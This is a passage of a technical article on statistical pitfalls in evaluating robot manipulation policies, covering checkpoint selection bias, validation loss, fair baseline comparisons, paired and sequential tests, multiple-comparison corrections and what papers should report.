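When researchers can't do even a second training run, Jordan and colleagues recommend making weaker claims about rankings and doing more experiments on how a method works. For example, Yang and colleagues changed the instruction while the robot was carrying a cube, and the robot put the cube on the newly named plate. Such a test can show whether a particular checkpoint uses the instruction, without further training. A laboratory that can do only one pretraining run can still measure how well its released model works, but it can't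 tell how much of an improvement came from a new data mix and how much from a lucky run.

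## Choosing which checkpoint to report

Checkpoints from the same training run can have very different success rates. *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which introduced the policy of that name, also trained a recurrent network on a simulated task in which a robot assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. Averaged over three training seeds, the best checkpoint of each run succeeded in 67% of episodes, while the last ten checkpoints averaged 31%. Either number could appear in a results table as the network's success rate. Some of the gap may reflect real changes during training, but some is luck, because the checkpoint with the highest score is often one whose test episodes happened to be easy.

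### Why the best score is too high

Suppose a run has ten checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 50%, and researchers test each one for 20 episodes. Let F(k) be the probability that one checkpoint has at most k successes. All ten have at most k successes with probability F(k)¹⁰, so the expected number of successes for the best one is

Σ (1 − F(k)¹⁰), summed over k = 0, …, 19,

which is about 13.4 out of 20, or 67%. If the researchers tested the winning checkpoint again, it would average 50%.

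With M equally good checkpoints and n episodes each, the expected best score is approximately

p + c_M × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where c_M is the expected largest of M draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three checkpoints, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. The bias therefore shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes and grows slowly with the number of checkpoints. The table gives the expected best score when every checkpoint's true rate is 50%.

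| Checkpoints tested | 20 episodes each | 50 episodes each | 100 episodes each | 500 episodes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 59% | 56% | 54% | 52% |
| 10 | 67% | 61% | 58% | 53% |
| 50 | 75% | 66% | 61% | 55% |

Real checkpoints aren't equally good, so choosing the one with the highest test score also tends to raise the true success rate. If the true rates of ten checkpoints vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each checkpoint is tested on 20 episodes, the highest-scoring one will on average score about 73% and have a true rate of about 60%.

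Repeating the procedure with several training seeds doesn't remove the bias, since the best score of every run is too high. Choosing the best score can even make the result look more precise. In the example with ten equal checkpoints, the best score has a standard deviation of six or seven points between runs, compared with 11 for a single checkpoint.

The bias also favours whichever method researchers test more often. If they report the best of ten checkpoints for a new method but test only one checkpoint of an equally good baseline, the new method will lead by 17 points on average. Tuning has the same effect, since trying ten learning rates with ten checkpoints each gives 100 candidates and raises the expected best score to 77%.

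### Four rules for choosing

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced robomimic, a widely used set of simulated tasks and human demonstrations, in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. They evaluated each policy at regular intervals during training, using 50 episodes each time, and averaged the highest score from each run over three seeds. Policies that received object positions as numbers were evaluated 40 times per run, and those that used camera images were evaluated 30 times. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 50% throughout training, its highest score in 40 evaluations would average about 65%. The actual overestimate is probably smaller, because early checkpoints rarely score highest and scores near 100% have little room to rise. All methods with the same kind of input were evaluated the same number of times, so comparisons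 between them are more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

Reporting the last checkpoint introduces no selection bias if the researchers fix the length of training in advance. Mandlekar and colleagues used this rule on real robots, where testing every checkpoint was impractical. However, the last checkpoint may happen to be a poor one. Policies also learn at different speeds, as Murooka, Motoda and colleagues (2025) found in *RoboManipBaselines*, so a fixed training length can favour policies that learn quickly.

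For each robomimic task, *Diffusion Policy* reports the result of the best checkpoint and the average result of the last ten, saved 50 epochs apart. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) The choice between these results can change which method appears better. The table compares the recurrent network with two versions of Diffusion Policy, all using object positions. In the handover task, two arms pass a hammer between them, and the demonstrations come from people of varying skill.

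| Method | Handover, best | Handover, last ten | Tool hanging, best | Tool hanging, last ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 62% | 20% | 67% | 31% |
| Diffusion Policy, convolutional | 68% | 46% | 50% | 30% |
| Diffusion Policy, transformer | 62% | 35% | 100% | 87% |

On tool hanging, the recurrent network leads the convolutional version by 17 points under the first rule and by one under the second. On the handover task, it ties with the transformer version under the first rule and trails by 15 points under the second.

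A bug also reduced the number of different initial states on these tasks from 50 to 22, which makes lucky scores more likely. But the recurrent network's drop on the handover task is too large to be luck alone. If its true success rate had stayed at 20% throughout training, the best of 90 tests with 22 episodes each would average about 43%, not 62%, so the network must have been better at some earlier point. Averaging the last ten checkpoints avoids selection and reduces noise, but it measures a typical late checkpoint, not the one a laboratory would choose to install.

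Averaging helps less if researchers first select what to average. In *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, Yu and Mooney (2022) trained DeL-TaCo, a policy that receives both a demonstration and an instruction for each new task. They evaluated it every 10,000 training steps by running two episodes on each of 102 test tasks, which gave 80 to 90 evaluations per seed. They averaged each evaluation over three seeds and reported the mean of the ten highest averages, 25.8%.

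This figure covers 6,120 episodes, selected from roughly 50,000 using results on the test tasks themselves. If the true rate had been constant, choosing the best ten of 85 evaluations would have added about three points. That is much less than in the ten-checkpoint example because each evaluation pools 612 episodes. The best alternative, a policy given only the demonstration, scored 20.8% under the same selection rule, so much of the bias should cancel when the two are compared.

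*Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), a study outside robotics, chose a checkpoint on 150 development examples and fixed that choice before testing on 945 others. In robotics, researchers often use the same episodes to choose a checkpoint and to report its results. *WireCraft* (2026), a simulated cable-handling benchmark, kept each policy's three best checkpoints at reaching the target, then reported results for both reaching and the harder step of inserting the connector. It describes these figures as optimistic. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) compared six finalists on 100 scenarios for each of four tasks and states that its confidence intervals do not correct for choosing the best one.

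### Whether validation loss can choose for us

Researchers would save many robot hours if they could choose a checkpoint without running it. They usually try to do this with *validation loss*, the training objective computed on demonstrations that the policy did not train on. Mandlekar and colleagues found that choosing by validation loss or taking the last checkpoint lowered success by 10% to 100% relative to the best checkpoint. The best checkpoint's score was inflated because it was selected for being the highest, so luck may explain some of the small drops, but it can't explain the large ones.

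*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* examined the question with ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5, trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations of putting a ball in a basket. The study scored 82 checkpoints on 25 unseen demonstrations and compared the scores with the results of 930 real-robot episodes. It measured validation loss and *action error*, the average difference between the actions a policy outputs and the recorded ones. The two can disagree because all the policies except ACT learn by repairing deliberately corrupted actions, and their loss measures that repair rather than the final output.

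The table shows rank correlations between action error and success on the robot. A value of −1 would mean that a lower error always went with a higher success rate.

| Policy | All checkpoints | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among checkpoints with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
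| Diffusion Policy, initial pauses removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, original data | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

Policies trained on more demonstrations had lower action error and succeeded more often, which explains the correlations in the first column. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, action error did not predict which would succeed more often, although ten episodes per checkpoint may have been too few to detect a moderate relationship.

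Action error was also misleading when comparing policies. At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5 had nearly equal errors (4.98 and 5.11), but they succeeded in 38% and 73% of episodes. The difference came almost entirely from episodes in which SmolVLA never moved, a failure that can't appear in human demonstrations. In episodes where the arm did move, the two policies succeeded about equally often, and SmolVLA's action error predicted its success well, with a correlation of −0.81.

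The study also computed both measures for 700 checkpoints saved during training. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, validation loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint and then rose two- to fivefold, while action error stayed level or fell by as much as 29%. Choosing by validation loss would always have given a checkpoint from the first tenth of training. But the study ran only final checkpoints on the robot, so it can't show which measure would have found the best checkpoint within a run.

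Neither validation loss nor action error is a safe default for choosing a checkpoint. In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) trained policies on eight simulated two-armed tasks with ten seeds each, and evaluated each run's 12 checkpoints over 200 episodes each. Validation loss ranked the best checkpoint first in 31% of runs and action error in none, compared with 8% for a random choice. In their 1,800 real episodes, both measures tended to rank Diffusion Policy checkpoints in the reverse order of success, but agreed moderately with success for π0.5.

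One reason is that an average gives every error the same weight. Kim and colleagues added noise to a trained policy in two ways that changed its action error by the same amount. Small noise throughout the task lowered the success rate by 4 points, but larger noise added only while the robot aligned a lid with a box lowered it by 40 points.

Their own score, RACE, ignores deviations no larger than the usual differences between recorded actions in similar situations. It multiplies the scores of successive steps, so an early mistake reduces the credit for everything after it. RACE ranked the best checkpoint first in 44% of runs and among the top three in 75%. It works less well when its settings aren't tuned to each task, and the researchers advise using it to choose checkpoints for robot tests, not to replace the tests.

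### The problem with held-out combinations

If researchers testing for recombination choose a checkpoint by its score on held-out combinations, those combinations become a *validation set*, meaning data used to make choices, and no untouched test remains. The same happens if they use that score to choose learning rates, training lengths or versions of a method.

Researchers who choose a checkpoint by its score on demonstrated tasks may pick one that does badly on held-out combinations. In the diagonal cube-and-plate benchmark, for example, a checkpoint that only matches colours can score as well on the demonstrated pairs as one that follows the instruction.

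Late checkpoints may pose a particular risk. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) measured *pass@k*, which is how often at least one of k attempts from the same initial state succeeds. If q(c) is the success probability from state c, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − q(c))ᵏ over initial states. A checkpoint that succeeds half the time from every state has the same average success as one that always succeeds from half the states and never from the rest, but the first has a pass@10 of 99.9% and the second 50%.

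As training continued, pass@k for large k peaked and began to fall while average success was still rising. Success became more reliable from easy states and rarer from hard ones. The policies' errors on unseen demonstrations grew most in situations with few similar training examples. Held-out combinations often have few similar training examples, so a late checkpoint could score higher on demonstrated tasks but lower on held-out combinations, although the study did not test this.

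### Dividing the combinations three ways

A better design uses separate combinations for training, for choosing checkpoints and settings, and for the final test. In the cube-and-plate grid, the four same-colour pairs could remain the training set. Four of the other pairs, chosen so that each cube and each plate appears once, could be used for selection, leaving eight for the test. The selection pairs need scenes and a success rule but no demonstrations, so the training set doesn't shrink.

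Shrinking the test set from 12 pairs to eight increases the part of the standard error that comes from differences between pairs by about 22%. Selection also takes time. Running ten checkpoints for 20 episodes on each of four pairs requires 800 episodes, or more than 13 hours on a real robot at a minute each. Testing only three checkpoints would reduce this to four hours.

Researchers can recover some of the lost precision by testing every checkpoint on all 12 held-out pairs and dividing the pairs into two groups of six. They choose a checkpoint using the first group and score it on the second, then swap the groups and average the two scores. Every pair then contributes to the result, but no checkpoint is scored on the pairs used to choose it. The two chosen checkpoints may differ, so the average measures the training and selection procedure rather than one set of weights.

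### Retesting the chosen checkpoint

After choosing the best of several checkpoints, a laboratory can run it again and report only the new episodes. In the ten-checkpoint example, 100 new episodes would give an average score of 50%. Adding the original 20 would raise it to about 53%, so the old episodes should stay out of the final count. The retest also needs new initial states, because a policy that succeeded by luck from the old ones could do so again.

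The laboratory must retest only one checkpoint or report every checkpoint it retests. If it retests five and reports only the best, the result is biased upward again, though less so with more episodes. Retesting on the same combinations corrects only for lucky episodes. A checkpoint that won because it happens to handle those combinations well will do well on them again, so a claim about other combinations still requires a test on combinations not used to choose the checkpoint.

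## Comparing two policies fairly

One policy may score higher than another because of a better training method, better data, more favourable test settings or luck. A fair comparison uses the same data and test settings for both policies, then estimates how much of the difference in scores could be due to luck.

### What has to be equal

To compare two training methods, researchers should give both the same demonstrations, pretrained model, training budget and number of tuning attempts. For held-out combinations, both also need the same split and the same access to the test instructions, which CRAFT trains on and standard fine-tuning doesn't. The tests should use the same initial states, success rule, time limit and execution settings. Few comparisons meet all these conditions, and the choice of baseline can determine the result.

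In *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) test SG-LL, a method that adds two parts to π0.5. One part represents the scene's 3D layout. The other predicts a compact description of the scene ten steps ahead and passes it to the network that outputs actions. The team ran SG-LL and several baselines on the same 10,030 episodes of LIBERO-Plus, and SG-LL succeeded in 86.2% of them.

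| Baseline | Trained on LIBERO-Plus data | Success | SG-LL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official π0.5 checkpoint | no | 84.4% | 1.8 points |
| π0.5 after 10,000 more training steps | yes | 82.6% | 3.6 points |
| SG-LL trained without passing on the prediction | yes | 86.7% | −0.5 points |

SG-LL trained on LIBERO-Plus data for 10,000 steps and the official checkpoint did not, so the extra data could explain the 1.8-point lead. The second baseline tests this: it is π0.5 trained on the same data for the same number of steps. Its score fell, so the data alone didn't help. But the baseline's training updated π0.5's own action network, while SG-LL left that network unchanged and trained only the new parts. The baseline's score may have fallen because further training damaged that network.

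The third baseline is the most similar to SG-LL and did at least as well, so SG-LL's lead over the official checkpoint isn't evidence that predicting the future scene helps.

The result also depends on how researchers remove a component. Switching off the prediction in the trained SG-LL policy lowered success on the Spatial suite from 93.9% to 90.6%, but a policy trained without the prediction scored 92.2%. Switching off a part that a network has learned to rely on can exaggerate that part's contribution.

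Equal training steps don't guarantee equal computation. On CALVIN, SG-LL and the baseline started from the same model and trained for 10,000 steps on the same data. SG-LL completed an average of 0.725 tasks per five-task chain, and the baseline completed 0.580. But SG-LL trained for almost five hours and the baseline for less than an hour and a half, on different machines. Both scores are also far below 4.52, the best imitation-learning result that Jiang and colleagues list for this version of CALVIN. SG-LL's lead over the baseline may show only that it learns faster at the start.

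### How much test settings change the score

*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* examines the effect of changing one test setting while keeping the model's weights fixed. One such setting is the *execution horizon*, the number of predicted actions a robot carries out before the policy receives a new observation. On LIBERO's Object suite, π0.5 succeeded in 85.7% of episodes with the default horizon of 50 from its public configuration, and in 98.2% with a horizon of ten. A paper that used π0.5 as a baseline and kept the default would underrate it by 12.5 points, far more than the usual gap between leading policies on LIBERO.

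Using the same horizon for every policy can be unfair because no single horizon suits every model. On the Long suite, shortening the horizon from their default of 50 to five raised the success rates of five models by 4 to 18 points, but a horizon of five lowered X-VLA's from 91.0% to 58.2%. It is fairer to spend equal effort choosing a horizon for each policy, using tasks outside the final test, and to report the choice.

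The exact wording of the instruction can matter even more. LIBERO-Plus adds technical parameters, such as camera settings, to about 85% of its instructions. When this text was removed and ten models were retested, eight models' scores changed by at most 8.2 points on any suite, but a version of SmolVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus rose from 7.3% to 59.0% on the Object suite. π0 led this model by 36.5 points with the original instructions but trailed it by 12.4 without the extra text. LIBERO-Plus was designed to test changes in the scene, but its scores also partly reflected how well models tolerate irrelevant words.

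The choice of initial states can hide a difference between two policies. With a horizon of ten, X-VLA scored 97.8% on the standard Object suite and π0.5 scored 98.2%. The researchers then moved the target object by 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only the placements where another model succeeded at least 75% of the time, which showed that the tasks were still possible. From these placements, X-VLA succeeded in 22.1% of episodes and π0.5 in 89.5%.

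If a new setting changes one policy's success rate by δ₁ and another's by δ₂, the gap between them changes by δ₁ − δ₂, so a setting that affects both equally leaves the gap unchanged. In most cases, the gap changed but the order of the policies did not. For example, moving from a horizon of 50 to 10 did not change which policy did better in any of 40 comparisons. A ranking is usually more reliable than the size of a lead.

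Some settings never appear in a paper at all. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed *vla-eval*, a program for running many policies on many benchmarks, and checked it by reproducing published scores. Small mismatches with the original code had large effects:

- Reading the robot's state from the wrong source lowered X-VLA's score on LIBERO from 97.8% to 42%.
- A different convention for describing rotations lowered OpenVLA-OFT from 95% to 56% on the Long suite.
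- Treating absolute positions as relative movements produced a score of 0%. The two kinds of action have the same format, so the data alone don't reveal the mistake.
- Leaving out an undocumented crop of the camera image cost OpenVLA about 3 points.

After finding these problems, the team came within 2.1 points of the published LIBERO scores for all six models. Its SimplerEnv scores were still 1 to 8 points below the published ones.

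### Copied and rerun baselines

Many papers save work by copying their baselines' scores from earlier publications, but any hidden difference in settings then affects the comparison. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* shows how much rerunning a baseline can matter. It adds a 3D reconstruction network to GR00T N1.5 and tests the resulting model on eight RoboCasa kitchen tasks, with 75 episodes each.

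| Policy | Source of the score | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| RS-CL, the best copied baseline | earlier paper | 59.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 with early fusion | new test | 69.7% |
| GR00T N1.5 unchanged | new test | 71.7% |

Early fusion, one of three ways the researchers added the new network, scored slightly lower than the unchanged model, which they fine-tuned and tested under the same conditions. It led the copied baselines by 10.7 points. None of the three versions differed significantly from the unchanged model on average. The researchers chose the best of the same 15 checkpoints for every model they tested.

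Rerunning a baseline can understate its performance, because researchers usually know their own method better than someone else's. For example, researchers who ran X-VLA with the wrong state source would report 42% for a policy that can score 97.8%. Researchers should therefore report the published score beside the rerun one. If the rerun score is much lower, that is a reason to look for a mistake before claiming an improvement.

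### Comparing the same episodes in pairs

When two policies start from the same initial states, researchers can make a *paired comparison*, which looks at the results episode by episode. Chen and colleagues did this for SG-LL and the official π0.5 checkpoint:

| | π0.5 succeeded | π0.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| **SG-LL succeeded** | 7,986 | 661 |
| **SG-LL failed** | 484 | 899 |

The policies had the same result in 8,885 episodes, so only the other 1,145 can show which is better. Let b be the number of episodes in which only SG-LL succeeded, c the number in which only π0.5 succeeded, and n the total. The gain is

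(b − c) / n = (661 − 484) / 10,030 = 1.76 percentage points,

and its standard error is

√[((b + c) / n − ((b − c) / n)²) / n] = 0.34 percentage points.

If we treated the results as two unpaired sets of 10,030 episodes, the standard error of the gain would be 0.50 points. The 95% interval for the gain is 1.1 to 2.4 points with pairing and 0.8 to 2.7 without it. The team would have needed about 2.2 times as many unpaired episodes for the same precision. Pairing helps here because some episodes are hard for both policies, and that shared difficulty cancels out when we subtract one result from the other. It helps less when a policy's random choice of actions often changes the outcome from the same initial state.

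*McNemar's test* uses only the episodes in which the policies disagree. If the policies were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 661 to 484 would be about two in ten million. A split of 5 to 0 has a two-sided p-value of 0.06, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six disagreements, and six are enough only if they all favor the same policy.

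Abuelsamen calculates that detecting a 20-point difference in success rate with 80% power takes 57 pairs of episodes if the two policies' outcomes differ in 30% of episodes. Without pairing, distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 70% one takes 93 episodes for each policy.

The paired interval applies only to the tasks tested. SG-LL's gain varied across suites, from 1.0 points on Goal to 2.9 on Spatial, so a claim about other tasks would again require treating tasks, rather than episodes, as the sample.

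### Why two checkpoints are not two methods

A paired test compares two particular sets of weights, so it can't account for differences between training runs. Chen and colleagues trained SG-LL with additional seeds, and the table gives the results for three of them.

| LIBERO-Plus suite | Official π0.5 | SG-LL, seed 42 | SG-LL, seed 43 | SG-LL, seed 44 | SG-LL without the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
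| Spatial | 91.0% | 93.9% | 92.8% | 92.1% | 92.2% |
| Object | 88.3% | 90.3% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 90.4% |
| Goal | 80.0% | 80.9% | 81.5% | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| Long | 79.0% | 80.2% | 83.8% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| All episodes | 84.4% | 86.2% | 87.0% | 86.4% | 86.7% |

The 1.8-point gain comes from seed 42. On the Long suite, seeds 42 and 43 differ by 3.5 points, about twice that gain. Even an unpaired test gives p ≈ 0.001 for this difference, although both policies come from the same method.

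The extra seeds also cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that passing on the prediction helps with some tasks and harms others. That conclusion is based on paired tests with seed 42, in which SG-LL did significantly better on Spatial than the version without the prediction (p = 0.002) and significantly worse on Long (p = 0.0004). But with seeds 43 and 44, SG-LL did about as well as that version on Long, and with seed 44 it did no better on Spatial. Both significant differences may therefore come from one unusual training run.

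The gain over the official checkpoint is better supported, because every seed beat it on every suite. The average gain is 2.1 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 3.2 if we treat the three overall scores as the sample. This interval is wider than the one from the paired test because it includes the variation between SG-LL's training runs. It still treats the official checkpoint as fixed, so showing that one training method beats another would also require several training runs of the baseline.

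### What published averages can prove

Readers usually see only two averages, so they can't count the episodes in which the policies disagreed, but they can work out how those disagreements could have split. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 490 of 500 episodes and a new one in 495. The new policy may have succeeded everywhere the old one did and in five more episodes, for a split of 5 to 0. Or the two may have failed in entirely different episodes, for a split of 10 to 5. The table gives the p-values from a one-sided McNemar's test, which checks only whether the new policy is better.

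| New policy's successes | Fewest possible disagreements | Most possible disagreements | What the averages show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 493 of 500 | 3 to 0, p = 0.13 | 10 to 7, p = 0.31 | The gain can't be significant |
| 495 of 500 | 5 to 0, p = 0.03 | 10 to 5, p = 0.15 | The gain may be significant |
| 498 of 500 | 8 to 0, p = 0.004 | 10 to 2, p = 0.02 | The gain must be significant |

Jiang and colleagues, whose small probe nearly matched the best LIBERO scores, used this idea to audit claims of record performance. For each claim, they compared the new score with the previous best score named in the same paper. They used a test related to McNemar's that calculates the variance separately within each task, and derived two limits for the reported gain. If the gain is below the lower limit, no set of episode results that fits the averages would be significant at the 5% level, and if it is above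 the upper limit, every such set would be.

The share of record claims above the upper limit was 19.8% on LIBERO, 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The shares are higher on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 partly because fewer papers report results on them, so the scores are further apart.

Many of the remaining gains on LIBERO could be significant, and the episode results would show which ones are, so these figures don't mean that four out of five records are false. Some papers tested the two policies on different episodes, which makes the limits stricter than necessary. A provable gain doesn't always mean the method is better, because the audit can't detect a lucky training run, a checkpoint chosen for its test score or a badly configured baseline.

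### Comparisons on real robots

Physical conditions change between episodes, so a real-robot test can never be perfectly paired. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating between the policies within one session, so that a change in lighting or a worn gripper affects both. The person running the test should not know which policy is in control. Otherwise, they may place objects more carefully for the policy they prefer or judge its borderline attempts more generously.

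Even a careful test may have too few episodes to show which policy is better. In one example, two robot arms flip a pancake and put it on a plate. Policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 episodes (83%) and policy B in 11 of 17 (65%). If we assume that all success rates were equally plausible before the test, there is still an 11% probability that B is better. With ten times as many episodes and the same success rates, that probability would be close to zero.

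A test can be useful even when it doesn't show which policy is better. In another blind comparison, two policies had to put an energy bar on a tray. They succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 episodes, which is far too close to rank them. But six of the first policy's seven failures involved grasping the bar, while the second policy picked it up every time and failed only at placing it. The researchers would therefore need to fix different problems in each policy.

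*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, uses a larger protocol. Abuelsamen reports that the team runs 50 episodes per task, policy and condition on real robots, and 200 in simulation. The evaluators don't know which policy is running, and the policies run in random order for each initial state. Abuelsamen notes that the team set these numbers of episodes without deriving them. For success rates near 50%, the usual formula for unpaired tests gives 80% power to detect a difference of about 27 percentage points with 50 episodes per policy, and about 14 with 200. Pairing and averaging over several tasks make smaller differences detectable.

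RoboArena's hundreds of blind comparisons come from seven institutions, so its ranking doesn't depend on one laboratory's tables or lighting. However, Abuelsamen found that the RoboArena paper gives neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials for each policy. Without them, readers can't tell whether a policy is reliably better than the one ranked just below it.

### Stopping a test early

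With an ordinary significance test, each check of the results during an evaluation is another chance to find a significant difference by luck. If two policies are equally good and a team tests at the 5% level ten times, at equal intervals through the planned episodes, the probability of at least one false finding is about 19%.

Stopping as soon as the new policy is ahead is much worse. If two equally good policies have different outcomes in 20 episodes, the new one has an 82% chance of being ahead at some point.

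A *sequential test* lets a team check the results after every episode and stop once the evidence is strong enough. In a simple version, the score starts at 1 and episodes in which the policies agree are ignored. The team multiplies the score by 1.4 whenever only the new policy succeeds and by 0.6 whenever only the old one does. If the policies are equally good, the score stays the same on average, since half of 1.4 plus half of 0.6 is 1. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore declare the new policy better once the score reaches 20, which happens after 9 disagreements to 0 or 12 to 2. This is stricter than a one-sided test with a fixed number of episodes, where 5 to 0 would be enough, because the team can stop at any time.

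In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder and colleagues (2025) developed a more efficient sequential test for robot policies. Abuelsamen cites their finding that scoring partial progress cut the trials needed to establish a difference from 80 to 18. Researchers who stop early also need a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that remains valid whenever they stop.

### Many comparisons at once

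Testing many tasks or policies creates a similar problem. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* compares three modified policies with the original on eight tasks, which makes 24 tests. If none of the modifications had an effect, we would still expect about one significant result, and the study found three. On the task of moving an object from the sink to the counter, early fusion raised success from 65.3% to 80.0% (p = 0.019) and another modified policy raised it to 84.0% (p = 0.007). On the reverse task, that second policy lowered success from 93.3% to 76.0% (p < 0.001).

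The *Bonferroni correction*, which the Toyota team also uses, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the probability of one or more false findings at or below 5%. For 24 tests, the threshold is 0.0021, and only the drop from 93.3% to 76.0% remains significant. A paper that reported only the sink-to-counter task would have given the opposite impression of the method. *Holm's method* is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/24, the next with 0.05/23 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it gives the same result as the Bonferroni correction.

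The correction makes significance especially hard to reach for individual held-out combinations. With 12 pairs of cubes and plates, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0042. If each policy has five episodes per pair, as in the real-robot test of CRAFT, even 5 successes against 0 gives p = 0.008 by Fisher's exact test, so no result on a single pair could be significant. Researchers should therefore choose one main comparison in advance, such as the average over all held-out combinations, and use the results for single combinations to decide what to test further.

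### What a paper should report

*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* proposes a six-item reporting card for test conditions. Together with the advice of Kress-Gazit and colleagues and the problems described above, it suggests this list for a comparison on held-out combinations:

- the demonstrations, pretrained model, training steps and number of settings tried for each policy
- the split, and any use of the held-out combinations or their instructions during training
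- the rule for choosing checkpoints, and the data used to choose them
- the initial states, exact instructions, success rule, time limit and execution horizon
- the number of successes and episodes for each policy on each combination, with a file of individual results that identifies the initial state
- the score of every training run
- the difference between the policies with its confidence interval, and whether the interval covers variation in episodes, combinations or training runs
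- which baselines the researchers copied and which they reran, with the published scores beside the new ones
- for real robots, the order of the episodes and whether the evaluator knew which policy was running
- the number of comparisons, the main comparison chosen in advance and the rule for ending the test
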